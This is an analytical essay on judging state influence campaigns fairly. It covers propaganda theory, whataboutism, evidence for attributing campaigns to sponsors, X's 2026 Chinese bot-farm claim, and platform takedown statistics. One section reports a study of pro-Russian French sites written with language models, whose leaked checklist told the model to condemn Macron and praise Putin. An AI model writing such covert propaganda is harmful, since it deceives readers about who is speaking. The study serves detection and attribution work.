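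Leiter and Leiter criticize the theory in *Not Your Grandfather's Propaganda*, asking what anyone gains by calling worthy rhetoric propaganda at all. Stanley's book treats the 1965 civil rights march at Selma as a model of acceptable propaganda, although the marchers simply marched peacefully and let the country see the violence that met them. Leiter and Leiter also think Stanley's focus on betrayed ideals misses simpler cases, such as the false claims about Iraqi weapons that helped build American support for the 2003 invasion. A judge who looked only for betrayed ideals might overlook false claims like these.

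Hyska (2023), in *Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda*, challenges theories, including Stanley's, that tie propaganda to irrationality in the audience. Hyska draws on the ethnographer Lisa Wedeen's work on Syria, where the state praised its president, Hafiz al-Asad, as the country's "premier pharmacist". According to Wedeen, nobody believed it. The praise showed that the state could fill the media with whatever it liked, so Syrians who concluded that the state was powerful were reasoning well. A judge who asks only whether posts fool their readers would give such a campaign a score of zero.

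These disputes show that a judge who scores aims is taking a position on contested political questions, including which ideals are valuable and which policies damage them. Aims may still be relevant, but hidden sponsorship and fake accounts are easier to assess without settling those questions, so a judge needs criteria for conduct whatever it decides about aims.

The best reply to the objection is to accept that such factors can matter and turn them into criteria. A judge can consider an aim, a type of government or a role in a war if it states the criterion in advance and applies it to everyone. For example, a rule might treat deception by a state resisting an invasion as less serious than deception by the invader. This rule favours Ukraine over Russia without naming either, and in 2003 it would have favoured Iraq over the United States. Anyone who likes the first result has to accept the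 second or identify a further difference between the cases, which then becomes part of the rule.

Type of government is a similar criterion. Covert campaigns may be worse when the government behind them faces no free press or competitive election, because its own citizens have little chance of exposing or stopping them. That counts against China, and equally against Saudi Arabia, an American partner. But type of government can also count against a democracy. A democracy that uses fake citizens to defend open discussion in a foreign debate damages the ideal it invokes, which looks a lot like Stanley's undermining propaganda. Both arguments have some force, so a judge who uses this criterion has to explain which way it counts and why.

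A rule stated in advance can still single out one country. A rule against "one-party states with more than a billion people" names no country, but today it can apply only to China. Each criterion therefore needs a reason that would make sense to someone who didn't yet know which party it would hurt. The harm done by a campaign's threats easily passes that test, but population fails unless the judge can explain why a large country's deception is worse than a small country's.

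The judge also has to decide whether a campaign was deceptive separately from whether the deception was excusable. Who started a war may affect the second question but not the first. If a Ukrainian agency ran 200 Telegram accounts under invented Russian identities, a model should report that the accounts were fake. It can then add that self-defence makes the deception less blameworthy, if its criteria include self-defence. Combining the two judgements in one score would let sympathy for Ukraine change a finding of fact.

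### False equivalence and whataboutism

The premise that two campaigns are alike is often the weakest part of the argument. A false equivalence treats cases as alike when they differ in a relevant way. Calling the two campaigns about American AI identical would be a false equivalence, since only the Chinese operators invented people. But any two campaigns differ in some way, even if only in language or month, so a partisan can always find a distinction. A difference is a reason for a different verdict only if it is relevant under the stated criteria.

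Learning more facts can change which cases look alike. In one of Bowell's examples, a manager asks Taylor to work over the weekend but excuses a colleague, Rowan, who has a hockey final. The request looks unfair, but less so if Rowan gave up a match to work on an earlier weekend. Similarly, two networks of 500 fake accounts might look equivalent until an investigator finds that one also sent threats to exiled journalists.

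Whataboutism is answering a criticism by pointing to someone else's wrongdoing. Bowell traces the idea to arguments about Northern Ireland in the 1970s, when defenders of the Provisional IRA met each condemnation with a list of British abuses, and notes that Soviet propagandists used the same tactic in arguments about human rights. Today, a Russian official might respond to a report on fake Russian accounts by asking about the covert operations of Pentagon-linked contractors. Those operations took place and deserve scrutiny, but they give no reason to doubt the report.

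The same question becomes fair when the issue is the judge's consistency. Barceló Aspeitia (2020), in *Whataboutisms and Inconsistency*, analyses cases where someone relies on a general premise in one case but acts against it in another, even though an analogous argument would apply it there too. In the paper's example, from the television drama *The Good Wife*, a wedding planner refuses to serve a gay couple, supposedly because her religion forbids her to plan sinners' weddings. A lawyer then gets her to admit that she has planned weddings for divorced people, although Jesus condemned divorce and never mentioned homosexuality.

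According to Barceló Aspeitia, the lawyer is asking for the planner's real reason for refusing the gay couple, as well as pointing out an inconsistency. If the planner promised to turn away divorced clients too, the lawyer would still suspect that religion wasn't her real reason. The accusation is fair when there are grounds for that suspicion, but otherwise it is likely to derail the discussion.

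This analysis suits language models because they readily give reasons for their ratings. Suppose a model calls a Chinese network propaganda "because it uses fake accounts", then describes an American network with equally fake accounts as a grassroots movement. Fake accounts can't be the whole explanation for the first verdict. Barceló Aspeitia allows that people can be unaware of their own reasons, and a model's written rationale may likewise leave out whatever changed the score, so the inconsistency doesn't show that the model is concealing anything.

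A "what about" question can also reveal missing evidence, even when a judgment is consistent. Aikin and Casey, two philosophers who study argument, treat such questions as challenges to whether someone has considered all the evidence or made the right comparison. If a model calls a Russian network's two million views "massive", it is reasonable to ask about other campaigns, because their figures might show that two million views is ordinary.

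A complaint about double standards can be justified without showing which verdict was wrong. Bowell imagines a boy, Billy, who refuses to tidy his room because his father let his brother go out and leave an equally messy one. Billy may be right that this is unfair, but his room still needs tidying. Similarly, a model that calls only one of two matching fake networks deceptive should normally call the other deceptive too. Calling neither deceptive would also be consistent, but both verdicts would then be wrong.

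### One rule with unequal outcomes

Unequal totals are weak evidence of a double standard, as a 2024 study of Twitter by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues in *Nature* shows. People often infer one from them anyway. According to the magazine Reason, for example, J. D. Vance attributes disparities in social media enforcement to political bias.

MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes a study of 9,000 Twitter users, drawn at random from 100,000 who had shared hashtags about the US election in October 2020. Half had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, or roughly 880 and 200 accounts.

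Before the election, people in the Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites as people in the other group. To measure quality, the researchers asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the trustworthiness of 60 sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories: mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Because critics might suspect fact-checkers of leaning left, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of laypeople, and those ratings also showed about a fourfold difference. MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation* adds that the difference remained when only Republican laypeople supplied the ratings.

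A rule against sharing low-quality news would therefore have affected the Trump group more even if Twitter had applied it without regard to politics. The researchers found similar links between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets, which covered 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. David Rand, a co-author, said their basic point would hold if liberals had shared more misinformation and been suspended more.

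The study doesn't prove that Twitter was fair. The authors accept that some bias may have existed and that the politically active users they studied don't represent Americans in general. Twitter also suspended people for other reasons, such as spam and threats, so the two ratios (4.4 for suspensions and about 4 for links) could be similar partly by coincidence. Detecting a double standard would require comparing users who behaved alike but supported different candidates.

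Another objection is that a link to an unreliable site can lead to an accurate article, and most posts contain no link at all. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, respond by using Community Notes, the system in which X's users write corrections to individual posts. X rates a note as helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other endorse it. Of 19,569 helpful notes written between January 2023 and June 2024, about 70% were on posts by Republicans, or 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. A random sample of posts contained more from Democrats, so the difference wasn't due to Republicans posting more.

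Republican posts attracted only 60% of the notes that users proposed, so the gap widened under the requirement for agreement. The requirement should have narrowed the gap if left-leaning volunteers had caused it by targeting Republicans. The size of the gap is less certain, because it fell to 1.7 to one when Renault and colleagues used a single method to infer each user's party. The system may also miss some of the most divisive falsehoods because, according to MIT Sloan, partisan disagreement can stop a helpful note from appearing.

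This doesn't settle which behaviour platforms ought to punish. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, analysed how more than 13 million Twitter users shared messages by members of Congress from 2009 to 2019. Liberals shared messages that a standard classifier rated as more toxic. They weren't studying suspensions, but a platform that punished toxic language instead of unreliable news might well have sanctioned more liberals. A platform could enforce either rule evenly, and each could still favour a different party. A critic can reasonably question why a platform chose one rule over the other without claiming that it enforced the rule unevenly.

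### Two thought experiments

A hypothetical port city is about to vote on leasing its docks to a foreign company. The American embassy opposes the lease and buys newspaper advertisements under its own seal. A Chinese contractor supports the lease through 300 invented dockworkers on Facebook. Both campaigns make accurate claims and reach about 50,000 people. A model trying to look fair rates each campaign 3 out of 5 for deception.

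The equal scores are unfair to the embassy, which deceived nobody about who was speaking. They also remove one reason to be honest, because the embassy got no credit for signing its advertisements. If the Chinese embassy had bought the advertisements and an American contractor had invented the dockworkers, the American campaign should have scored higher.

Now suppose both governments pay for free video courses on economics in Kenya. Each puts its name on every video, spends the same amount and selects true facts that flatter its own system. The model gives both programmes 0 for deception and 2 for reach. But in its summary, it calls the American courses "public diplomacy", a common term for a government's open efforts to win over foreign audiences, and the Chinese courses "propaganda".

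The scores are equal, but a minister who reads only the summary will think one programme is more sinister. Both terms accurately describe both programmes, because propaganda in the textbook sense can be open and true, but they affect readers differently. Hyska observes that leftists have often called their own promotional material propaganda without meaning any criticism, while people nearer the political centre use the word almost exclusively to condemn.

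Slanted wording can arise without anyone choosing it on purpose. Hyska cites Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky, who presented data suggesting that the mainstream American press gave more coverage to atrocities by US adversaries, and more sympathy to their victims, than it gave to atrocities by the US and its client states and to the victims of those. They attributed the pattern to commercial pressures and reliance on official sources, not to a censor's orders. A model that learned from such coverage could reproduce its vocabulary even while scoring every campaign correctly. For the courses in Kenya, the phrase "government-funded videos" would work for both.

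## The evidence needed to say who is behind a campaign

The two governments in the Kenyan example put their names on their videos, but the sponsor of a covert campaign hides, so a judge has to infer the sponsor's identity from traces the operators left. To hold every suspected sponsor to the same threshold, the judge has to say what kind of evidence it has and what that evidence can establish.

Pamment and Smith (2022) sort the evidence for who is behind a campaign into technical, behavioural and contextual kinds. They wrote *Attributing Information Influence Operations* for NATO's strategic communications centre and a European centre that studies hybrid threats. They started from cybersecurity, where investigators can often recognise a hacking group by its tools. Influence campaigns rarely leave such distinctive traces. Most of the visible evidence is how accounts behave and what they post,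 and other people can imitate both.

### Technical, behavioural and contextual evidence

Technical evidence covers digital and financial traces, such as IP addresses, domain registrations and payments. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong example. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked for websites that carried on the outlets' work under new addresses. They counted a site as part of RT's network only if it matched on at least two technical indicators, such as a shared IP address or a shared Google Analytics code, which sends several sites' visitor statistics to the same account. A forger could paste RT's code into an unrelated site, but would find it much harder to also run that site from RT's server.

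Other technical clues are weak. A cheap VPN can hide a user's location. Smith and colleagues also examine fondfbr.ru, the website of a Russian foundation that spread a false story about Ukraine deporting children to Spain. The site is registered to a "Private Person", shares its IP address with about 1,700 other sites, and uses free security certificates. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that harmless sites can have all these features. The foundation's origin is more informative, because Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Internet Research Agency, also established the foundation.

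Behavioural evidence is about how accounts and outlets act, such as when they post and whom they copy. In one of the Russian cases, at least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets carried a fake story about Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers attacking each other. The news agency RIA Novosti cited the Telegram channel of a propagandist, Andrey Marochko, but another agency, TASS, had published the story before Marochko posted it. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign of central coordination, but Marochko might have given TASS the story before posting it on Telegram. Three other outlets published identical text and pictures at the same time, which is harder to explain by chance.

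Operators can fake behaviour with some effort. Investigators used to give weight to accounts posting only during office hours in Moscow or Beijing, but an operator can schedule posts or hire people in another time zone. At a workshop described in *Influence Operations Researchers Want Guidance on Best Practice* (Jackson, 2022), about 30 leading investigators rated such clues and gave posting hours a medium value. Some added that coordination may show that accounts work together but gives little evidence of who they work for.

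Contextual evidence, which includes a campaign's messages, language, timing and beneficiaries, is the easiest kind to fake. Anyone can repeat Beijing's slogans or add the grammatical mistakes of a Russian speaker, and Pamment and Smith warn that operators can design a campaign to look like someone else's. Some people also sincerely share a government's aims. The workshop therefore rated agreement with a government's position and quirks of language as low-value evidence.

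A theory that circulated in 2026 relied heavily on this kind of evidence. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) describes a report that claimed Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists were working together to stop data centres. The report offered little direct evidence, and several of the groups it named denied receiving Chinese funding. Slower construction in the United States might well help China, but it would also please residents who worry about their electricity bills, so the benefit to China doesn't show who organised the opposition.

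The evidence that workshop participants found most valuable was mostly found offline or inside an operation, such as financial records, private chats where operators made plans, and shared advertising accounts or cryptocurrency wallets. Participants also warned that several weak signals don't necessarily add up to a strong one. Ten posts that echo a Chinese official count as only one clue, because a sincere admirer of that official could have written them all.

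### Who can see the evidence

Pamment and Smith also sort evidence by who holds it. Anyone can study open sources, such as public posts and company registers. Platforms and private firms hold proprietary data, such as login records. Intelligence agencies hold classified material, including intercepted communications. Combining the three kinds of evidence with the three kinds of source gives nine categories, and few investigators have access to all of them.

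Open sources are sometimes enough to identify who is behind a campaign. In one of Pamment and Smith's scenarios, a journalist joins a closed social media group that mixes vaccine disinformation with real health advice. Several accounts have ties to a web domain that a public relations company owns, and the company's site mentions a relevant contract. Pamment and Smith grade the technical evidence as high-confidence and the behavioural and contextual evidence as medium-confidence.

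More often, outsiders rely on a platform's attribution. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 research reports on influence operations and found that 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited somebody else's, 10 added evidence to somebody else's and 4 named nobody. In one case, Graphika said it could not independently verify a platform's claim that Russian military intelligence had run a network. Governments publish even less. Officials blacked out 46% of the section on influence operations in the Mueller Report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election.

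Five articles that blame Russia for the same network may all repeat one platform's unpublished finding. A model that searches the web or learned from such reports will be far too confident if it counts them as five confirmations.

Pamment and Smith add a legal and ethical assessment of whether to publish an accusation. A platform may worry about losing access to a market, and a government may worry about diplomatic retaliation. In April 2020, for example, the EU's diplomatic service reportedly softened a report on Covid-19 disinformation after pressure from Beijing. Such worries can explain why an investigator stays silent, but they are not evidence of who ran the campaign.

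### Confidence levels and degrees of state involvement

Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) adapts the framework for the company's threat analysis centre. It keeps the three kinds of evidence but drops classified sources and the legal and ethical assessment. Analysts have to use words such as "probably" and "assess", and they choose one of three confidence levels:

- **High:** the information is good, or the question allows a solid judgement. The judgement can still be wrong.
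- **Moderate:** the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level.
- **Low:** the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or there are serious doubts about its sources.

Microsoft took these definitions from US intelligence practice. They describe the quality of the evidence and don't give a probability. An analyst might estimate a 60% chance that a network is Iranian and still have low confidence in that estimate, because it depends on a single anonymous source.

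Smith and colleagues place several confidence scales on one range from 0 to 100. There, Microsoft's "high confidence" means 60 to 79 and "very high" means 80 or above, although Microsoft's own paper has neither those numbers nor a "very high" level. Smith and colleagues then rate one of their own cases as "high" at 80% or more. A model that borrowed this vocabulary could find support for calling either 65% or 85% "high", so it needs one fixed meaning for the word before it is told which party is suspected.

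Investigators may attribute a campaign confidently and still know little about a government's role in it. They might know only that the operators were in Russia. With more evidence, they might link the operators to an organisation, then that organisation to the state, and finally identify the people involved and whose authority they acted under. Phrases such as "Kremlin-backed" blur these differences. The Internet Research Agency wasn't state-owned, for instance, though Pamment and Smith think it likely that it acted on the government's behalf or under its instructions.

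To describe the state's role more exactly, Smith and colleagues adapt a scale that Jason Healey designed for cyberattacks. Its lowest levels cover governments that try to stop an attack or ignore it. The table lists the levels at which a government takes part.

| State involvement | What the government does | Evidence that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged | Encourages outsiders who run the campaign | Officials repeat or endorse its messages |
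| Shaped | Gives outsiders some support and coordinates informally | Contacts with officials; messages that change when the official line changes |
| Coordinated | Coordinates outsiders and helps them, often secretly | Contracts, information sharing or technical help |
| Ordered | Directs outsiders to act on its behalf | Proof of command, with substantial money or technical support |
| Executed or integrated | Controls the campaign directly | Proof that government staff and resources ran it |

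Another category covers rogue officials who run a campaign without their government's approval. Evidence that a government encouraged a campaign is mostly public, whereas proof that it ordered one usually isn't. Evidence of encouragement is also weak, because officials often repeat popular messages they had no part in creating.

### The tests on Russian campaigns

Smith and colleagues, writing for the NATO centre and Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications, tested the framework on several Russian operations. Their fullest test concerned posts about corruption in Ukraine. Analysts collected more than 130,000 messages from July to December 2023 and found 86 clusters that they thought were probably parts of influence operations.

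The technical evidence included Telegram channels that reposted identical material within one to three minutes. Many of the posts came from one channel, Politika Strany, and the channels that forwarded them imitated local Ukrainian news outlets. The behavioural evidence included 11 accounts that left 19 nearly identical comments under Ukrainian media posts. The comments matched templates from the Telegram channel Digital Army of Russia. As contextual evidence, the analysts noted that the messages resembled Russian state propaganda and became more frequent around political events, such as President Zelenskyy's visit to the United States in December 2023.

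Smith and colleagues concluded with high confidence that the operation was "state-shaped to state-coordinated" by Russia, though they acknowledged having no payment records or contracts. More broadly, they found that a robust attribution needs independent indicators from at least two of the three kinds of evidence, a stated confidence range, and a list of missing evidence.

There is good evidence that somebody coordinated these channels, and the comment templates make a Russian connection likely. The evidence for state coordination is weaker. According to the report, proof at that level would often consist of contracts, shared information or technical support, which the analysts couldn't see. "State-shaped" fits the evidence better, though even that label requires some link to officials beyond similar messages.

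The reasoning also risks being circular. The analysts defined pro-Kremlin channels as those that regularly spread messages in line with Kremlin propaganda, then counted the similarity between the operation's messages and that propaganda as evidence of Russian involvement. Because they had selected the material partly for this similarity, the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

All the test cases concern Russian or pro-Russian activity, so they can't show whether investigators would reach equally firm conclusions about a Western government. Suppose a network of Telegram channels reposts stories about corruption in Moscow within three minutes of one another. The channels imitate local Russian news outlets, accounts copy comments from a channel called Digital Army of America, and activity rises before a summit. The messages match State Department statements, but nobody has found a contract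 or payment. An investigator who accepts the Russian verdict should conclude with high confidence that the United States shaped or coordinated this network. Anyone who finds that conclusion too strong should also be less confident in the Russian verdict, or identify evidence that only the Russian case has.

For a real test, investigators would need to select Western material in the same way. If they label a channel "pro-Kremlin" for repeating Kremlin messages, they would have to apply the label "pro-Washington" on the same basis, and it would cover a great many sincere journalists and activists. Counting the innocent channels labelled "pro-Washington" would help show how reliable the "pro-Kremlin" label is.

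Investigators would also need platform data on Western networks, such as the pro-Western one that Twitter and Meta removed in 2022, and a publisher willing to accuse an ally. Pamment and Smith note that Russia's annexation of Crimea and its interference in the 2016 US election gave investigators a political basis for naming it "without controversy". Nearly half of the attributions in their sample named actors in Russia, and Pamment and Smith thought that familiarity with Russian methods, legal precedent and strategic priorities had heavily skewed the distribution.

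### X's 200,000 "suspected Chinese" accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that its safety team had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts" and found a bot farm of roughly 200,000 accounts. Of these, 200, or 0.1%, had posted about AI and energy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". X published sample posts, including cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich while families paid the bills. According to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*, X didn't list the accounts or say what the rest of the network had posted.

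Outsiders have added some evidence. Engadget noticed that the sample illustrations also appeared in OpenAI's June report. This overlap links at least some of the accounts to the operators OpenAI had described. Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, then searched an archive of suspended X accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he found 90 posts, all from January. The posts predate OpenAI's report by months, so the accounts can't have copied the illustrations from it.

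| Claim | Evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts worked together | X's description of a bot farm; a shared hashtag and similar posts on data centres | Probable for the data-centre accounts; X's word alone for the rest |
| The operators were in China | X's unpublished data; illustrations that match OpenAI's report | Probable for some data-centre accounts; "suspected" for the rest |
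| The Chinese government directed them | None from X; OpenAI thought the operators likely worked for a contractor with provincial-government clients | Open |
| The network's purpose was to slow American AI | Posts by 200 accounts; nothing about the other 199,800 | Open |
| The posts affected public opinion | At least 59 accounts with no engagement | No sign of an effect |

DiResta asks whether the 200 accounts formed a dedicated campaign or were one theme in a much larger spam operation. If the operation's other accounts mostly advertised gambling sites, for example, its purpose would look more like renting out bots for profit than obstructing American AI.

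In terms of her distinction between effort and impact, the figure of 200,000 measures only effort. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement and told Business Insider that "no real humans" had seen the posts. That is good evidence that these accounts failed, but they are fewer than a third of the 200 accounts. X probably also suspended them before they could attract followers, which may partly explain why they failed. And a network whose posts mostly fail can still have a rare success. DiResta reports that one tweet in the 2022 midterm archive had 31,303 engagements, though most tweets there received no likes.

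The news coverage often went further than the evidence. The Axios headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* implies that the Chinese state was responsible and that its campaign was working, but X had shown neither. The article says that organic opposition is "very real" and cites a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 12 percentage points more than in a survey from February and March. The posts Linvill found had ended in January, so they are a poor explanation for the increase.

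TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* says in its headline that the bots posted to "thousands of followers", which is hard to reconcile with Linvill's findings. A model that summarised headlines like this one would report a successful Chinese state operation. Axios notes that X's owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that depend on data centres. His interest is a reason to want the data behind X's claim, but it doesn't show that X was wrong.

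DiResta thinks X was right to remove the accounts, since even failed networks can build credibility over time. But she warns against using the accounts to dismiss real opposition, and says some on the American left made the same mistake with "Russian bots" after 2016.

### What text alone can reveal

A model often has only the text of a campaign. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) shows how much investigators can learn from text alone. The paper examines 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitated news outlets. Two outside investigators, the French government agency VIGINUM and the threat-research team Insikt Group, had already linked the sites to Storm-1516, the pro-Russian campaign behind the false stories about Zelenskyy. The paper compares these articles with 2,385 human-written ones on similar subjects from the French press group SIPA Ouest-France.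 Both sets date from December 2024 to December 2025.

On average, the propaganda articles were vaguer, more negative and more opinionated than the newspaper articles. About 11% of their sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in the newspaper articles. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that these differences have several possible causes, because the two sets differ in authorship, purpose and type of publisher. An honest but badly sourced French blog might look much like the propaganda.

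The most revealing evidence was published by accident. On 50 of the 84 sites, the operators had left in text that the AI model should have kept out of the article, such as comments on its own instructions. One article contained the model's ten-point checklist of completed steps, which included rewriting the source in French, removing references to other media, condemning President Macron and Zelenskyy, and describing Putin positively. Icard and colleagues used another AI model to find these leaks and didn't check its accuracy against human labels, so the total of 50 sites is approximate, but the checklist is clear.

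They also tried to identify which model had written the articles. Their method assumes that a language model changes AI-written text less than human-written text when asked to rewrite it. They measured how similar each article was to its rewritten version:

similarity = 1 − (number of character edits ÷ length of the longer text)

If turning a 2,000-character article into its rewrite takes 600 edits, the similarity is 1 − 600/2,000 = 0.7. Insikt Group had suspected three models from Meta's Llama 3 family, so Icard and colleagues had those three and four others rewrite both sets of articles. As predicted, all three Llama models changed the propaganda less than the newspaper articles. But so did two models that nobody had suspected, Mistral and one built on it, and Mistral showed the largest difference. Gemma changed the propaganda more than the newspaper articles, and Qwen showed no significant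 difference.

The results are compatible with Llama 3 but don't rule out alternatives. Icard and colleagues compared group averages and gave no accuracy figure for classifying individual articles. A classifier might do poorly at that task, because the difference between the two sets explained only about 2% of the variation in articles' average similarity scores.

Even a perfect match would identify only the tool, not who used it. Anyone can download Llama 3, so a Russian contractor, a French activist and a spammer could all use it. The leaked checklist is more informative because it shows what the operator wanted, but a sincere French admirer of Putin could have written the same instructions. Icard and colleagues started from the link to Storm-1516 that VIGINUM and Insikt Group had already made, so their study doesn't show whether a model that saw only the articles could have worked out who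 was responsible.

### A minimum for naming anyone

These cases suggest that a model assessing a campaign should state what kinds of evidence it has, then its confidence, and only then a name. A model's earlier words shape its later ones, so if it starts with "China", it may then give evidence mainly to justify that answer. Putting the evidence first doesn't guarantee a fair judgement, since the model may lean towards a country as soon as it reads the posts, but a reader can at least check whether the evidence supports the name.

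The model also needs to require the same minimum evidence for every party. A reasonable minimum for saying where a campaign came from is two independent kinds of evidence, at least one of them hard to fake. Naming a government as the sponsor should require more, such as a contract, a payment or instructions that connect the operators to officials. Messages that merely suit a government shouldn't count towards either minimum.

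This rule is stricter than the one Smith and colleagues used. In their corruption case, a model following it could report a coordinated network with probable Russian links, but could not say that the Russian state had coordinated it. Governments hide their contracts, so a strict rule will let some of them escape blame. Someone more worried about missing a state operation than about making a false accusation could therefore defend a looser rule, but would then have to accept accusations against the United States and Ukraine on equally weak evidence.

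Given only a few dozen pasted posts about electricity bills, a model that followed the rule would answer that the evidence was only contextual and the operator was unknown. If the analyst added OpenAI's report, the model could answer that OpenAI considered a Chinese origin likely, based on data that outsiders can't check. It could probably give a more confident answer about who paid for the American influencer videos, because reporters described offers of payment and a written brief, which are close to the evidence that investigators value most.

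## What the public record of removals shows and hides

Counting the takedowns that platforms have announced is one way to start finding out which governments run covert campaigns. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives a running total of 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China, among networks from 81 countries.

The record of removals raises a language model's prior that a campaign is Russian or Chinese, and it can also affect the model's training data. Meta filters the training data for its own models to exclude content from known influence operations. Such a filter can catch only campaigns that somebody has already found, so posts from undiscovered networks stay in the data, whichever side they served.

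A removal announcement is usually good evidence that a campaign existed. Totals by country are harder to interpret, because they also depend on where investigators looked, what they could prove and what their employers chose to publish.

### The countries that Meta and Twitter named

Mugurtay, Duygu and Varol (2024), in *Politics and Propaganda on Social Media*, compiled Meta's and Twitter's announcements from 2018 to 2022. They found that Meta had removed state-linked operations from 48 countries and Twitter from 22. They counted a Meta removal only if the company had connected the network to a government, military, political party or similar body, which left 116 of 196 operations. Russia accounted for 21 of Meta's removals, Iran for 12, Mexico and Myanmar for 8 each, and China for 4. Russia and Iran also topped Twitter's list, followed by China, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. The United States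 appeared once, on Meta's list.

Only 38 of Meta's 116 state-linked cases involved campaigns aimed at people in another country. In the rest, governments and parties were trying to manipulate people at home.

To find out what the named countries had in common, Mugurtay and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. The outcome was whether a platform had announced at least one state-linked removal for a country. The method estimates how the odds of a "yes", meaning its probability divided by the probability of a "no", vary with features of the country:

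log(odds) = b₀ + b₁·democracy + b₂·UN voting with the US + b₃·political stability + b₄·log(GDP per person) + b₅·log(population)

The democracy score comes from V-Dem, a research project that rates countries from 0 to 1 on elections, press freedom and civil liberties. The voting score measures how similarly a country and the United States vote in the UN General Assembly, which is a rough guide to their political alignment. The sample covered 168 countries.

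Less democratic countries were more likely to appear on each company's list. The coefficient on democracy, b₁, was −2.3 for Meta and −3.7 for Twitter. If two countries differed only by half a point on the democracy scale, the more democratic one had about 0.31 times the other's odds of appearing on Meta's list (e raised to the power −2.3 × 0.5) and about 0.15 times its odds of appearing on Twitter's. Countries with larger populations were also more likely to appear, and the study found no sign that the companies spared rich markets.

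Voting with the United States made no statistically significant difference to a country's odds of a removal on either platform. But the estimate is too imprecise to settle much about whether American companies spare America's friends. For Twitter, the reported standard error implies that a country 0.3 points closer to the US could have had anywhere from 0.12 to 1.8 times the odds of a removal, a range compatible with both strong favouritism and none.

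The study then asked whether alignment with Washington changes the link between democracy and removals. Its hypothesis was that authoritarian or oppressive governments closer to the US would face fewer removals, and Mugurtay and colleagues cautiously concluded that the results supported this. The coefficients seem to point the other way. In the Twitter model, the effect of UN voting on the log odds is:

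9.3 − 18.9 × democracy score

This comes to about +5.5 for an authoritarian country with a democracy score of 0.2, so closer alignment with the US went with more removals, and −5.8 for a democracy with a score of 0.8, where closer alignment went with fewer. If the pattern is real, Twitter did not spare authoritarian countries aligned with the US, but it may have spared democratic ones or had less to remove there. The evidence is weak because the interaction is significant only at the lenient 10% level, the equivalent result for Meta is not significant even at that level, and few countries have voting scores above 0.6. A similar interaction between voting and political stability is statistically stronger and also suggests more removals for unstable countries that vote with the US.

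These results don't show who runs the most campaigns, because they are based only on what the companies announced. Mugurtay and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that authoritarian governments may run more operations or the companies may choose to focus on them. The outcome is also recorded only as yes or no, so Russia's 21 removals count the same as another country's single one.

Counting only operations that a platform ties to a state can also hide Western cases. The paper says that Twitter never acted against an operation related to a Western democracy, although its own table lists two Twitter removals for Spain. The table has no Twitter entry for the United States, yet in August 2022 Twitter named the US and Britain as the presumptive origins of a network. The table's heading gives 2021 as the end date, and Twitter did not name a government in the 2022 case, so either could explain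 the omission.

### Google's count for the first half of 2026

More recent figures come from Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) and Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026). Each entry gives the number of YouTube channels or other accounts that Google closed, the language they used, and whom they supported or criticised. Most entries also link the campaign to a country. Adding up the entries gives these totals:

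| Linked to | Entries, Jan–Mar | Channels, Jan–Mar | Entries, Apr–Jun | Channels, Apr–Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 26 | 2,018 | 28 | 2,083 |
| China | 7 | 6,109 | 7 | 9,186 |
| Iran | 9 | 154 | 8 | 13 |
| India | 8 | 1,160 | 11 | 1,778 |
| United States | 2 | 294 | 3 | 277 |
| No named origin | 9 | 898 | 78 | 3,301 |
| All entries, including other countries | 91 | 15,730 | 158 | 18,524 |

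Russia had 13 entries for every American one in the first quarter and just under 11 over the half-year. Counted by channels, the half-year ratio was about 7 to 1. The choice of unit matters even more when comparing Russia with China. Russia had nearly four times as many entries as China but a little over a quarter as many channels. Almost all the Chinese channels, 15,125 of 15,295, belonged to one network that Google removes every month. X's August announcement about suspected Chinese accounts would likewise add 1 to China's total if counted as a single entry, or 200,000 if counted by account.

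One campaign can account for several entries. A campaign linked to a Russian consulting firm appears in all six months, and so does what looks like a single campaign against Moldova. Counting each once would reduce Russia's total from 54 entries to 44.

Only one of the five entries linked to the United States, covering 88 channels, supported the US government. Three concerned channels that criticised the United States or its government, and one backed an American party against another. Of the 54 Russian entries, 49 supported Russia. Counting only campaigns that promoted their own side therefore gives a ratio of 49 to 1, much wider than the overall 54 to 5. Neither ratio is a comparison of government operations, because Google usually names a country and not a sponsor.

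Sorting the entries by message gives a different result. Seven entries, with 1,039 channels, supported Ukraine or its government. Four supported the United States, including one linked to Colombia that also criticised Venezuela's government. One campaign, linked to Hong Kong, supported both Ukraine and the US. The only pro-Israeli entry covered 74 channels linked to France that posted in French against Iran and Palestine.

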